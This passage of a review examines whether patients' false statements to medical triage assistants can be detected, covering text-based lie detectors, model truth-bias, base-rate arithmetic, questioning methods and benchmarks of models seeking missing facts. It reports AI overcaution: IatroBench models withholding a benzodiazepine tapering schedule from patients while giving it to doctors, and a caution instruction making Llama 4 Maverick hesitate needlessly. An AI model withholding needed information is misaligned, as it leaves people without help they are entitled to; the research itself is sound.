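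None of the linguistic cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three datasets. Classifiers using those cues, fine-tuned language models and prompted language models all performed close to chance. On an older dataset of opinions about subjects such as abortion, the fine-tuned model scored about 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5.

The cues that did work in older datasets were inconsistent. Language that software rated as "authentic" was a sign of honesty when people wrote about their opinions, but a sign of deception when they described their plans for the week. A detector trained on opinions would therefore wrongly treat that cue as a sign of honesty in descriptions of plans.

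*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) also found that results depended heavily on the dataset. A small fine-tuned language model correctly classified 88.1% of the hotel reviews but only 67.9% of people's descriptions of someone they liked or disliked. The same people gave both the true and the false descriptions, so the model could not succeed by learning to tell two groups of writers apart. GPT-4o, which saw a few labelled examples, scored 55.7% on these descriptions and 79.6% on statements from real trials, though the trial labels came from verdicts, which can be wrong.

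The strongest objection to the Velutharambath study is that arguing for an assigned position is not much like lying. Debaters do it routinely, and nobody expects their wording to reveal whether they believe what they argue. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that persuasive writing may hide cues that would appear elsewhere, and that frightened people with a lot to lose may write differently. The study does show that a high score on an older dataset is poor evidence that a detector would work on patients, but it does not show that patients' lies are undetectable.

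### Which way language models lean

A prompted language model also has to produce an answer when the text provides little evidence. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested this with 700 statements from five datasets, including the hotel reviews and the trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash classified each statement as true or false. Each prompt described one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs the model also received passages from that theory's literature.

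The models' 39,200 judgements were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human figure. The extra passages made no difference. On average, the models called 58.3% of the statements true, which is also close to the human rate.

The choice of theory in the prompt had a small effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a large effect on how often the models labelled statements true. Truth-default theory holds that most people are honest and that listeners normally believe them. (Levine devised it, though Markowitz and Levine report that he took no part in setting up the models or analysing the results.) Models prompted with this theory labelled 88.1% of statements true and caught only 12.8% of the lies. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details that someone could check. Models prompted with this approach labelled just 32.2% of statements true, catching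 78.3% of the lies but recognising only 39.4% of the truths.

A hospital could therefore make its triage assistant far more suspicious by adding a paragraph to the assistant's instructions. This might look like an improvement if the hospital counted only the lies the assistant caught.

Other tests have found biases toward both belief and disbelief. Markowitz and Levine describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged nearly everything truthful, even with prompts meant to raise suspicion. In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to classify people talking about their friends as truthful and students questioned about cheating as deceptive. Velutharambath and colleagues found that models given a simple prompt usually classified texts as truthful. Smaller models classified more texts as deceptive when prompted to reason step by step, but this effect mostly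 disappeared in larger versions, which again tended to classify texts as truthful.

One small model's explanations of its mistakes help show why. It tended to treat accuracy as honesty. One participant believed that camels store water in their humps but argued, as instructed, that the humps contain fat. The model labeled this honest because it was correct. It would presumably have labeled the prisoner's statement in Sartre's story honest too, since the comrade really was in the cemetery. When it could not judge the facts, as with people's plans, it often treated a sincere tone as evidence of honesty.

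### What a flag is worth

Suppose a hospital's detector flags 74% of false statements and 26% of true ones (74% sensitivity and 74% specificity). This is optimistic because it assumes that the average from published tests would hold for the hospital's patients. The detector reads 1,000 statements, 100 of them false.

If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, a detector that catches 74% of lies and wrongly flags 26% of truths will flag 74 lies and 234 truths. Only 24% of its 308 flags are then correct, a figure known as the positive predictive value. If only 20 of the 1,000 statements are lies, this value falls to about 5.5%.

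| False statements in 1,000 | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 370 | 130 | 74% |
| 100 | 74 | 234 | 24% |
| 50 | 37 | 247 | 13% |
| 20 | about 15 | about 255 | about 5.5% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but published accuracy figures usually describe conditions like those in the first row. The surveys and urine tests described earlier show that nobody knows which row an ordinary clinic belongs in, and the right row probably differs between questions about smoking and questions about headaches.

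In the second row, a flag raises the probability that a statement is false from 10% to 24%. The absence of a flag lowers it to about 4%, since 26 of the 692 unflagged statements are lies. A flag might justify asking one more polite question, but a question easy enough to ask the 308 people flagged is probably easy enough to ask all 1,000, including the 26 whose lies the detector missed. A flag would not justify telling a nurse that the patient is lying, especially since she may trust it too much.

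A detector that still caught 74% of lies would need a specificity of about 92% for half its flags to be right if 100 of 1,000 statements were false, and 98.5% if 20 were. Raising the threshold for flagging a statement would improve specificity, but the detector would catch fewer lies.

Overall accuracy can be misleading when most statements are true. If 100 of 1,000 statements are false, a program that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when nine tenths of a dataset belong to one class, the average detector is right 83.6% of the time, which is worse than the 90% it would get by always naming the larger class.

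A lie detector wrongly flags some groups of honest people more than others. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that people writing or speaking in a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts that resemble lies. Patients who struggle to put their feelings into words could have the same problem. A detector that uses short answers as a sign of lying would flag these people visit after visit, so averaging its results over several visits would not clear them.

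### Denials, omissions and mostly true stories

Most of the research, 184 of the 289 reports, studied fabricated stories, and 120 reports used fake reviews. The false answers that patients are known to give are more often denials and omissions, which leave a detector much less to analyze.

A program that detects lies from text, however advanced, gives the denial "just a blood-pressure tablet" the same score whether or not the man who wrote it has taken sildenafil. At most, it can estimate how often people who write those words are lying.

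An omission may leave no text to analyze. A program might detect that someone dodged a question, but not if nobody asked the question or the form had no box for the subject. Information manipulation theory, one of the theories Markowitz and Levine tested, predicts that omission is the most common way to deceive. Models given this theory in their prompts caught 31.0% of the lies. The study's statements were not chosen to test omissions, so this result shows only that giving models the theory did not help them detect lies in general.

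Researchers rarely study omissions, probably because they are hard to label. A researcher who asks volunteers to write fake hotel reviews already knows the reviews are false, but to label an omission, the researcher has to know what the person knew, whether it was relevant, and whether they left it out on purpose. Ros and colleagues could identify false denials of suicide attempts only because the hospital had earlier answers and specialist assessments to compare the denials with.

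Lies embedded in a mostly true account are similarly hard to detect. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, point out that research usually treats a whole statement as either truthful or deceptive, though many statements are partly both. A patient might write ten accurate sentences about his pain and one false one about his medicines. A detector that gives the message a single score would base it mostly on the ten true sentences. To train a detector to find the false one, researchers would need to know whether each sentence is true, which few datasets record. Liars can also base a false account on something that happened to them, so even the invented part may contain realistic detail.

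People can adapt to a detector once they learn what it looks for, so one that works when a hospital installs it may become less accurate with use.

In the Markowitz and Levine study, the closest thing to the man's denial is a set of interviews in which students denied cheating in a trivia game. Ninety-four of the denials were honest and 18 were false. Each of the four models judged every denial, which gave 376 judgements of honest denials and 72 of false ones for each prompt.

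One prompt described psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that liars leak signs of emotion and effort. With this prompt, the models flagged as lies about 55 of the 72 false denials and about 282 of the 376 honest ones, so only 16% of the flags were right. With truth-default theory in the prompt, the models flagged 12 false denials and about 58 honest ones, and 17% of the flags were right.

Since 16% of the denials were false, picking students at random would have done about as well. Eighteen lies are too few for a precise estimate, and a model fine-tuned on denials might do better. But these students were answering an interviewer's questions about what they had done, which gave the models more text than a triage assistant gets from a man who types that he takes one tablet.

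## Asking better questions and checking against other evidence

If a man takes sildenafil but types only that he takes one blood-pressure tablet, a lie detector has almost nothing to analyse. But he might answer a different question more fully, and a pharmacy record might show the sildenafil even if he never mentions it. Staff can ask another question and check the record without deciding whether he is lying.

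### Questions that make the truth easier to tell

Clinicians have several techniques for asking about embarrassing subjects. A nurse can begin by giving the patient permission to admit something, for example by saying, "Many men take something for erections and don't think to mention it." She can ask how much or how recently instead of whether. She can also explain why the answer matters, or return to the subject once the patient is more at ease.

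*Smoking cessation in pregnancy*, a guide for maternity staff, estimates that up to a quarter of pregnant smokers deny smoking when their carer asks. It reports that replacing a yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one can increase accurate answers by as much as 40%. The woman chooses from five statements: she has never really smoked, she stopped before she knew she was pregnant, she stopped after she found out, she still smokes but has cut down, or she smokes about as much as before.

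When a question about smoking offers "cut down" as an answer, rather than only yes or no, a woman who has gone from twenty cigarettes a day to five can admit to smoking and still take some credit for the change.

The 40% increase is probably a best case. If at least three quarters of pregnant smokers already admit to smoking, a 40% increase would take the total above 100%, so the two figures cannot both apply to the same women. The guide also recommends a carbon monoxide breath test where one is available.

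A triage assistant could use the same method. It could ask the man with chest pain when he last took Viagra, Cialis or anything similar, rather than whether he takes any other medicines, and offer the answers "never", "more than two days ago", "in the past two days" and "today". His answer would also give staff the timing they need to apply the rule on nitrates.

The evidence for the other techniques is less encouraging. Survey researchers have tested forgiving preambles, mostly outside medicine, with mixed results. Explaining why a question matters ought to help people who keep quiet because they think a fact is irrelevant, as many did in the surveys by Levy and colleagues. But the notices that Masters and colleagues tested, some of which explained why accuracy mattered, did not seem to make people more truthful. That result may not apply to a nurse who says "one of our drugs is dangerous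 with Viagra", because she is giving a much more specific reason.

Asking about a topic again can also produce a worse answer. When the Chicago children's hospital asked young people again about suicide attempts they had once disclosed, many said no. Staff then had a contradiction to look into, but they couldn't tell from the repeated question which answer was true.

All these techniques are meant for people who hide things. They could backfire with someone who exaggerates. For example, a patient who wants strong painkillers can easily inflate his answer to "how bad does it get?"

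### An interviewer with a suspicion score

A program can also change its questions when an answer seems doubtful. In *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built MentalAED, a system that does this in simulated psychiatric interviews. They took profiles from transcripts of real interviews about distress and gave some profiles a habit of concealing or exaggerating. Language models then played the patient, the interviewer and two supporting roles in 377 sessions.

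The simulated patient has two numbers between 0 and 1, one for trust and one for stress. After each remark from the interviewer, the program updates both:

new value = old value + sensitivity × effect of the remark

Kind remarks raise trust, and pressure raises stress. In a made-up example, trust is 0.5, sensitivity is 0.5 and a sympathetic question has an effect of 0.3, so trust rises to 0.65. The patient's instructions are to disclose more when trust passes 0.6, and to become evasive or irritable when stress passes 0.7.

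The interviewer keeps a suspicion score, also from 0 to 1. After each answer, it looks for contradictions and for mismatches between the patient's words and behaviour, such as a patient who denies sadness but looks tearful. If the score is below a set threshold, the interviewer goes on to the next item on the psychiatric questionnaire. If the score is above it, the interviewer asks a follow-up question about the inconsistency. Another model then writes the diagnosis. If the interviewer has marked the patient as concealing, this model gives more weight to the interviewer's rating than to the patient's own. If the patient seems to exaggerate, it lowers the severity.

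The researchers compared this interviewer with one that only worked through the questionnaire. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 76.2% on severity and from 79.9% to 86.8% on the type of disorder.

Much of this gain probably came from one model picking up cues that another was instructed to give. The same pair of DeepSeek models plays both sides. The patient is told to write gestures between asterisks, and the interviewer is told to check answers against them. One concealment script tells the patient to deny a problem and then let slip mild signs of it. Real patients may give no such clues, and a triage assistant can't see the gaze or gestures of someone typing to it. The interviewer's instructions also mention the patient's "Profile History", and it is unclear how much of the patient's profile that includes.

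The comparison cannot show that the suspicion score caused the improvement, because the simpler interviewer lacked the whole reasoning step. An interviewer that reasoned about each answer but kept no suspicion score would have been a fairer comparison. The results also combine honest and dishonest patients, so some or all of the gain could have come from the honest ones.

The 76.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's more detailed results, which imply that the system correctly graded about 39 of 70 mild cases, 59 of 72 moderate ones and 2 of 8 severe ones, or 67% overall. Calling every case moderate would have scored 48%, close to the simpler interviewer's 50.3%.

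Fifty people with backgrounds in psychology or psychiatry rated short excerpts for dishonesty, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the suspicion score (0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The score was much better at separating the excerpts the raters considered reliable from the rest. But even perfect agreement would show only that the raters and the model responded to the same cues in a scripted patient.

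One published interview shows how hard the judgement is. A travelling performer says that life is good, talks openly about his drug use, and blames parties and late nights for his poor sleep and racing heart. The interviewer's suspicion that he is playing down his distress reaches 0.90. A real man who gave these answers might be depressed or might enjoy his life. The interviewer never obviously challenges him, and ends by thanking him for his openness.

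A stronger test would use human actors who have their own reasons to conceal or exaggerate, and would leave the gestures out of the text. Until someone runs that test, MentalAED is a plausible design for an interviewer, but not evidence that a model can get people to reveal the truth.

### What models and clinicians draw out

Models often fail to collect the facts even when patients aren't hiding anything. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), simulated patients gave at most three facts per answer. Each model could question them for up to ten rounds, and GPT-5 then made a diagnosis from the conversation. GPT-5 was right 40.4% of the time when it saw only the patient's main complaint and 85.2% when it saw the full profile. With the best model's questioning, it was right 69.2% of the time, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap. None of the four leading models tested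 collected as much as 40% of the relevant facts.

*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated patients who each hide concerns. Its 300 cases are built from an online forum where clinicians answer medical questions. The hidden concerns could be mistaken beliefs, fears, difficulties in communicating, or worries about cost.

The program scores each of the interviewer's turns on features such as emotional responsiveness and leaving the patient room to speak. From these, and from how closely the words touch on the hidden concern, it estimates how likely the turn was to bring the concern out. It then updates a running total:

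new evidence = α × old evidence + (1 − α) × latest estimate

If α is 0.5, for example, a turn rated 0.8 raises the evidence from 0.2 to 0.5. The patient reveals a concern when the evidence crosses a high threshold once or stays above a lower one for several turns. Asking whether the patient has "financial concerns" does not count, because a model could otherwise just go through the list of categories.

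In a separate task, the interviewer had to address the patient's main concern and guide them towards a suitable plan. Han and colleagues recruited 159 clinicians online and compared them with five models. The clinicians averaged 8.2 turns.

| | Concerns revealed, 8 turns | Concerns revealed, up to 20 turns | Main concern addressed, 8 turns | Main concern addressed, up to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
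| Human clinicians | 55.8% | – | 42.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 54.2% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 52.0% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.1% | 93.4% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Doctor-R1 | 34.8% | 76.2% | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 25.2% | 7.7% | 12.6% |

Clinicians did best when conversations of similar length were compared. Two small models scored very high in longer conversations, but this probably reflects the simulator's design more than their skill, since the simulator releases a concern after enough well-rated turns, whereas a frightened person can keep refusing. Qwen also made little use of the information it received. After its longer conversations, its written findings correctly named only 6.4% of the specific concerns.

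GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. It often guessed the right concern when the patient had never revealed it. A good guess could suggest a useful question, but it would be misleading in a record presented as the patient's own account.

When Doctor-R1, a model trained for medical questioning, was given 20 turns, it matched the clinicians' 42.7% success rate, but largely on different patients. Each succeeded in 65 cases where the other failed. In the cases where only the clinician succeeded, Doctor-R1 spent 89.4% of its turns reassuring the patient or giving instructions, and 0.8% asking about concerns. One patient with an injured knee lived on a remote island. The clinician found out that travel and cost were the obstacles and suggested a remote consultation. The island never came up in Doctor-R1's conversation, and the model recommended seeing an orthopaedic specialist.

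This happened even though Han and colleagues' evaluator rated Doctor-R1 as at least moderately empathetic in 75.9% of its turns, compared with 23.4% for the clinicians. A triage assistant with a sympathetic tone therefore still needs to ask about what the patient might be hiding.

The clinicians were mostly early in their careers and were typing to a program, so the study may underestimate what an experienced doctor can learn in person. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More importantly, these patients mainly kept quiet about their worries rather than defending a lie. A lie is probably harder to correct for, and in MedDialBench even long questioning did not reliably lead to the right diagnosis.

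### What other evidence can contradict

Outside evidence can help even when a patient sticks to a false story, but each kind covers only part of what he might say.

| Evidence | A statement it can contradict | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record | "I've never had heart trouble" | Anything no clinician wrote down |
| Dispensing record | "I've never been given sildenafil" | Whether he took a tablet last night, or got one from a friend |
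| Device data, such as a pill-bottle monitor | "I open the bottle every morning" | Whether he swallowed the tablet |
| Laboratory test | "I don't smoke" | Use too long ago for the test to detect |

Evidence can also look more independent than it is. If a nurse asked the man last year what he takes and wrote "one blood-pressure tablet" in his record, the record will match what he tells staff today, but both came from him.

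*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could both search medical records and question simulated patients. Its benchmark, PhysAssistBench, has 324 sessions based on real records from a Boston hospital. In each session a physician makes four requests, and the model decides whether to search the record, question the patient, or do both.

Some patients withhold critical information, such as having recently stopped a blood thinner, unless the model asks about that drug by name. The researchers wrote all the replies in advance, so asking more kindly or cleverly doesn't change the answer.

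In one session, the physician asks whether metformin, a diabetes drug, is still suitable. The record shows a current order for it and an acceptable kidney test. When the model asks about metformin, the patient says she stopped taking it weeks ago because it made her sick, and never told anyone. The patient was right and the record was misleading, though it did supply the name of the drug to ask about.

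The best use of records in triage may be to prompt questions. If a patient with chest pain once had a prescription for sildenafil, the assistant could ask whether he has taken any since yesterday, without accusing him of anything. But a tablet he got from a friend won't be in his record, so the assistant still has to ask everyone.

The 14 models that Du and colleagues tested scored an average of 26.4 points lower on requests that involved the patient than on those that used only the record. The requests involving patients also tended to be harder, because many required combining several sources, so the gap can't be attributed to patient interaction alone. The benchmark shows that models struggle to combine information from the patient and the record, but it doesn't show how often they would discover that a patient had withheld a medicine, because the researchers gave no separate score for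 those cases.

### Pregnancy tests whatever the patient says

Emergency departments already have one rule that does not rely on the patient's word. *Diagnosis of Intrauterine Pregnancy Despite the Presence of Etonogestrel Implant* (2022) advises staff to assume that every woman of childbearing age is pregnant until proven otherwise, because some scans and drugs can harm a pregnancy, and an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb, can kill the woman. *Pregnancy testing in women of reproductive age in US emergency departments* (2010) assessed hospitals on how often they test for pregnancy in women aged 14 to 50 with abdominal pain.

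Estimates of how often a denial is wrong vary widely. The 10% figure cited in the case report on the implant is the share of women with pain or bleeding and a positive test who had denied that they could be pregnant, not the share of denials that were wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women are pregnant, and 10 of them deny it, as do all 900 women who are not pregnant. Then 10% of the pregnant women gave a wrong answer, but only 10 of the 910 denials, or 1.1%, were wrong.

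Maimonides EM's *POTD*, a teaching post for emergency doctors, describes two studies that looked at denials of pregnancy. In the first, from 1989, 10% to 15% of denials were wrong. In the second, from 2006, 99.7% were right, and only one woman who said she was not pregnant tested positive. Minnerop, Garra and colleagues (2011), in *Patient history and physician suspicion accurately exclude pregnancy*, found no pregnancies among adult women who said pregnancy was impossible. They concluded that adults may not need routine pregnancy tests before scans or medication.

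Teenagers may be less reliable. *Teen pregnancy part 1 the first trimester* (Querin and Migliaccio) reports that 10.5% of adolescents whose pregnancy was discovered had denied having sex, and fewer than 10% had said at triage that they might be pregnant. Staff were partly to blame for the missed cases, since 68% of those patients had no menstrual or sexual history on file.

The newer studies suggest the rule is more cautious than necessary for adult women who are certain they aren't pregnant. But the test is cheap and quick, and a missed ectopic pregnancy can be fatal, so testing could be worthwhile even if nearly every denial is true. Testing everyone also detects pregnancies that women don't know about, and no one has to feel accused. Emergency staff have no comparable quick test for sildenafil.

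### The costs of checking everyone

Most checks reveal more than a pregnancy test does. Many of the people Levy and colleagues surveyed had hidden abuse or suicidal thoughts, partly to keep them out of their records. If a man comes in with chest pain, a triage assistant that can open his whole file may also read what he once told a psychiatrist. Restricting its search to medicines and allergies would protect much of his privacy with little harm to his care.

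Records also contain mistakes, and a program may treat an old entry as proof that the patient is lying. The metformin patient would have looked dishonest to a model that trusted the order in her file. In the Chicago hospital, some denials that contradicted an earlier disclosure were true.

Checking can also keep people away. A pregnant woman who expects a drug test at every appointment, and fears she will lose custody of her child if she tests positive, may stop attending. The clinic would then have neither her account nor a test result. This risk depends on what happens after a positive result, so a clinic that wants honest patients needs to consider those consequences as well as the accuracy of its tests.

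The United States has long debated checks on controlled drugs such as opioids. State databases called prescription drug monitoring programs let doctors see whether a patient already receives these drugs from another prescriber. Many doctors also see a risk score. NarxCare, a commercial product, turns a patient's prescriptions into scores of up to 999, which rise with factors such as the number of prescribers and pharmacies.

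Supporters argue that the scores help busy doctors notice dangerous combinations. Critics object that the company does not publish its full formula, and that people with complicated illnesses can score highly because they see many specialists. A sedative prescribed for a dog can also appear under its owner's name. A doctor who sees a high score may refuse treatment to someone who needs it.

The underlying record seems more useful than the score. If a doctor asks about a particular prescription, the patient can explain that it was for the dog, but he cannot explain a score if he does not know what produced it. Neither the record nor the score would help the man with chest pain, because sildenafil is not a controlled drug and these databases generally do not cover it.

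## Choosing advice and urgency when the account may be false

Suppose the man with chest pain tells the triage assistant that he hasn't taken Viagra or anything like it, and no record contradicts him. The nurse still has to decide whether to give him nitroglycerin. She can decide without knowing whether he is lying, but she needs a rough idea of how likely it is that he took the drug despite his answer and how bad each possible mistake would be.

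### How far to rely on a denial

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a denial, it gives:

P(fact | denial) = p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p)

The left side is the probability that the fact is true even though the person denied it. The base rate, p, is the share of men with chest pain who have recently taken sildenafil, and h is the chance that a man who has taken it admits it. The formula assumes that every man who has not taken the drug says so.

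Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10% and h is 60%. Of 1,000 men with chest pain, 100 have taken sildenafil, and 40 of them deny it. The other 900 deny it truthfully. So 40 of the 940 denials are false, and a man who denies taking the drug still has a 4.3% chance of having taken it.

Suppose that wrongly giving nitroglycerin is 50 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, which counts as one unit of harm. Giving the drug to all 940 men then causes 40 × 50 = 2,000 units, and withholding it from all of them causes 900. The two options are equally bad when the chance that a man took sildenafil is 1/51, or about 2%. The chance here is 4.3%, so the nurse should not rely on the denial.

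If 90% of the men who took sildenafil admitted it, only 10 of 910 denials would be wrong, so the chance that a man who denied it had taken it would be 1.1%. She could then rely on a denial. The break-even point is an admission rate (h) of 82%. A better question could therefore help the honest men too, because staff could safely give them a drug they would otherwise have to withhold.

The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate:

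| Share of men who took the drug | Share of them who must admit it before staff can rely on a denial |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 92% |

The decision also depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If wrongly giving the nitrate were only 20 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the threshold would be 4.8%, and the nurse could rely on the original denial. The Swedish registry study described earlier leaves doubt about how often the combination causes serious harm, so doctors could reasonably disagree about the ratio.

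Researchers can measure h by comparing answers with test results. In the Georgian smoking study, h was 83% for men and 39% for women. A hospital would need a similar study of sildenafil before it could use real numbers in the formula.

The nurse's best decision is the same for all 40 men because the calculation doesn't depend on whether each man lied, forgot or never knew he had taken the drug.

### Finding the statement that matters

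An assistant can check only a few things before a patient needs treatment, so it should focus on the single statement that would change its advice if false. To find that statement, it can draft its advice, then suppose that each of the user's statements is false, one at a time, and see whether the advice changes.

The man might say that he is 58, that he doesn't smoke and that he takes only a blood-pressure tablet. If he does smoke, heart disease is more likely, but nitroglycerin is no more dangerous. Nitroglycerin may be more dangerous if he has taken sildenafil. For a housing charity, the statement that determines the advice might be that the landlord will change the locks tomorrow, and the eviction letter would show whether this is true.

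*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a missing fact matters. It uses medical scores that add up points, where a total above a threshold calls for action. One, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

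A 78-year-old with high blood pressure already has 2 points, so he is at high risk whether or not he has diabetes. A 60-year-old with high blood pressure has 1 point, so his result depends on his answers about the other conditions. The missing facts don't change the result if the lowest possible score reaches the threshold or the highest possible score is below it.

Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models cases based only on scores that each model could explain correctly. When the known facts determined the result, the models were right 80% to 100% of the time. When the facts did not determine it, they correctly said so only 11% to 64% of the time. The researchers also examined 125 errors the models made when told to reason step by step. In 102 of them, the model had filled in a plausible value for a missing fact and treated it as known.

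Telling models to admit uncertainty helped with the unsettled cases but made some models hesitate needlessly. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 64% to 86% on the unsettled cases but fell from 81% to 62% on the cases it could have settled. The instruction seems to have made it more cautious in general rather than better at recognising which facts mattered.

The same method works for statements that may be false if the assistant treats each doubtful answer as missing. But a user could have lied about almost anything, so an assistant that demanded certainty would never finish checking. The probability calculation limits the number of checks, because a check is worth making only if the falsehood is likely enough, given the harm it could cause, to change the decision.

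Testing one statement at a time can also miss lies that change the advice only in combination. Suppose a 60-year-old man with atrial fibrillation denies having high blood pressure or diabetes. If one denial is false, his stroke-risk score is 1 and the advice stays the same, but if both are false, his score is 2 and the advice changes. Someone who hides one diagnosis from an insurer may well hide the other, so an assistant should also test combinations of statements that a user might falsify for the same reason.

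Finally, a check is useful only if someone will act on the result. *Prehospital consideration of sildenafil nitrate interactions* also reports a survey of paramedics. About half said they routinely asked about sildenafil, and about a quarter said that a patient's use of it would not change how they treated chest pain. The latter group needed training before a better question could help.

### Choosing a response

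An assistant that doubts a decisive statement can do several things besides believing or rejecting it.

| Response | When it works best | For the man with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional advice | The user knows the truth and will carry out the advice himself | At home, he should not use a nitrate spray if he has taken Viagra |
| An option that is safe either way | It costs little compared with the risky option | Staff treat the pain without a nitrate |
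| A further question | The user may have forgotten, misunderstood or felt embarrassed | The assistant asks when he last took any drug of this kind |
| A test or record | The fact leaves a trace that staff can check in time | The pharmacy looks for a prescription |
| Referral to a person | The decision needs an examination or expert judgement | A doctor decides how to treat him |
| Declining to answer | Any answer could do serious harm, and the user can get help elsewhere | This hardly ever fits, because he needs care now |

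Conditional advice can protect even a patient who has lied, but it is much weaker in a hospital, where a nurse gives the drug and the advice protects him only if he speaks up.

An option that is safe either way is often the best choice, because it makes the doubtful fact irrelevant. For angina, staff can use one of the alternatives to nitrates, and Medsafe advises them to consult a cardiologist in serious or complicated cases. Such an option isn't always available. If a woman denies suicidal thoughts, giving her a crisis number has almost no downside, but admitting her to hospital against her will could do great harm if she is telling the truth.

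The assistant's questions about medication need precise time limits. The American guideline advises against nitrates for 24 hours after sildenafil, but according to *Apparent Non-Response to Phosphodiesterase Type 5 Inhibitors in Erectile Dysfunction*, the drug's product information gives no interval after which a nitrate is acceptable. A hospital therefore has to decide which rule it follows before the assistant can determine whether a tablet taken two days ago matters.

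Declining to answer, even out of caution, can leave a person without information they need. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented models with matched clinical scenarios, framed as questions from either a patient or a doctor. All five models in the comparison shared more information with the doctor. One gave only the doctor a schedule for gradually stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly.

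This kind of caution also rewards lying. A chatbot usually can't check whether a user is a doctor, so a patient who falsely claims to be one may get the schedule that the chatbot withholds from an honest patient. If the information is safe only under certain conditions, explaining those conditions to everyone would often be better.

### Whether models notice what is missing

A model has to recognise that it doesn't know enough before it can choose among these responses. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, tested this by revealing patients' stories in stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, or recommend either an ordinary appointment or urgent care. Eleven models responded to 269 such stages.

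When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the rate rose to 33.5%. Their most common mistake was to recommend an ordinary appointment too early. When the patient clearly needed urgent care, the models recommended it 72.9% of the time without the instruction and 75.8% with it.

Some of these failures may be less harmful than they look. The scoring put each reply in one category, even though a reply could contain advice, emergency warnings and questions. When a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", one model gave self-care advice, listed reasons to call an ambulance and asked its questions at the end. Hua and colleagues point out that a dizzy person could struggle to find the next step in this reply. But the warnings might help someone who would not have answered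 the questions truthfully.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) found that models answered vague health questions prematurely far more often when there was no obvious danger, a pattern that matters more for concealment. The study gave five models 861 health questions and counted replies that committed to an answer when the model should have asked a question, expressed doubt or sent the user for care. The average rate was 30%. For vague questions, the rate ranged across models from 5% to 36% when there were signs of urgency and from 73% to 96% when there was no obvious danger.

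Hiding a dangerous symptom makes a case look vague and harmless, the kind these models handled worst. Instructing the models to be cautious lowered the overall rate by only 4 to 8 points.

Instructions can do more when they specify an order. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), three models gave home-care advice in 9 of 12 conversations before the patient had answered any questions. With an added instruction, they never did. But in a case that involved vomiting, only one of the three models asked straight away about long-term illness or medicines with the instruction, and none did without it. A hospital that needs a particular fact should probably tell the assistant to ask for it specifically.

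Models also skip questions when the request seems administrative. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that health assistants often processed requests such as prescription refills without asking any clinical questions, even for patients with complicated medication. The share of conversations with acceptable triage ranged from 32% to 88% across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on safety 94% of the time but on triage only 36% of the time, so a good general safety score does not show that a model asks enough.

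Even a model that asks questions may stop before it has enough information. Models often did so in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on problems in medicine and four other fields, built so that the researchers knew exactly which facts were missing. In logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

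Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, had three models choose whether to diagnose a patient, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a clinician. They tested each of 50 synthetic cases with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence shown. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 resulting situations. With all the evidence shown, Qwen still asked for another fact in half the cases.

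Asking didn't clearly help Qwen, either. It reached the right diagnosis 43.8% of the time after receiving the fact it had chosen and 38.1% after a randomly chosen one, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and Wu also compared these results with a simpler test in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. Adding the options to ask or refer reduced correct diagnoses without significantly reducing wrong ones, so a hospital can't assume that these options alone will make a model safer.

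Permission to abstain affects how often models do so. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that adding an "abstain" option to medical exam questions affected abstention much more than removing key facts did. This suggests that the models responded more to the form of the question than to the missing evidence. But the option is often not enough. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, report that models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question itself.

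The measured rates also depend on who scores the answers. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, four models gave overconfident answers in 6% to 28% of cases. GPT-5.5's rate was 14% when it judged its own answers and 30% when three models from other companies judged them. In a sample of 50 replies, the model judges accepted 66% to 84% as suitably cautious, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%.

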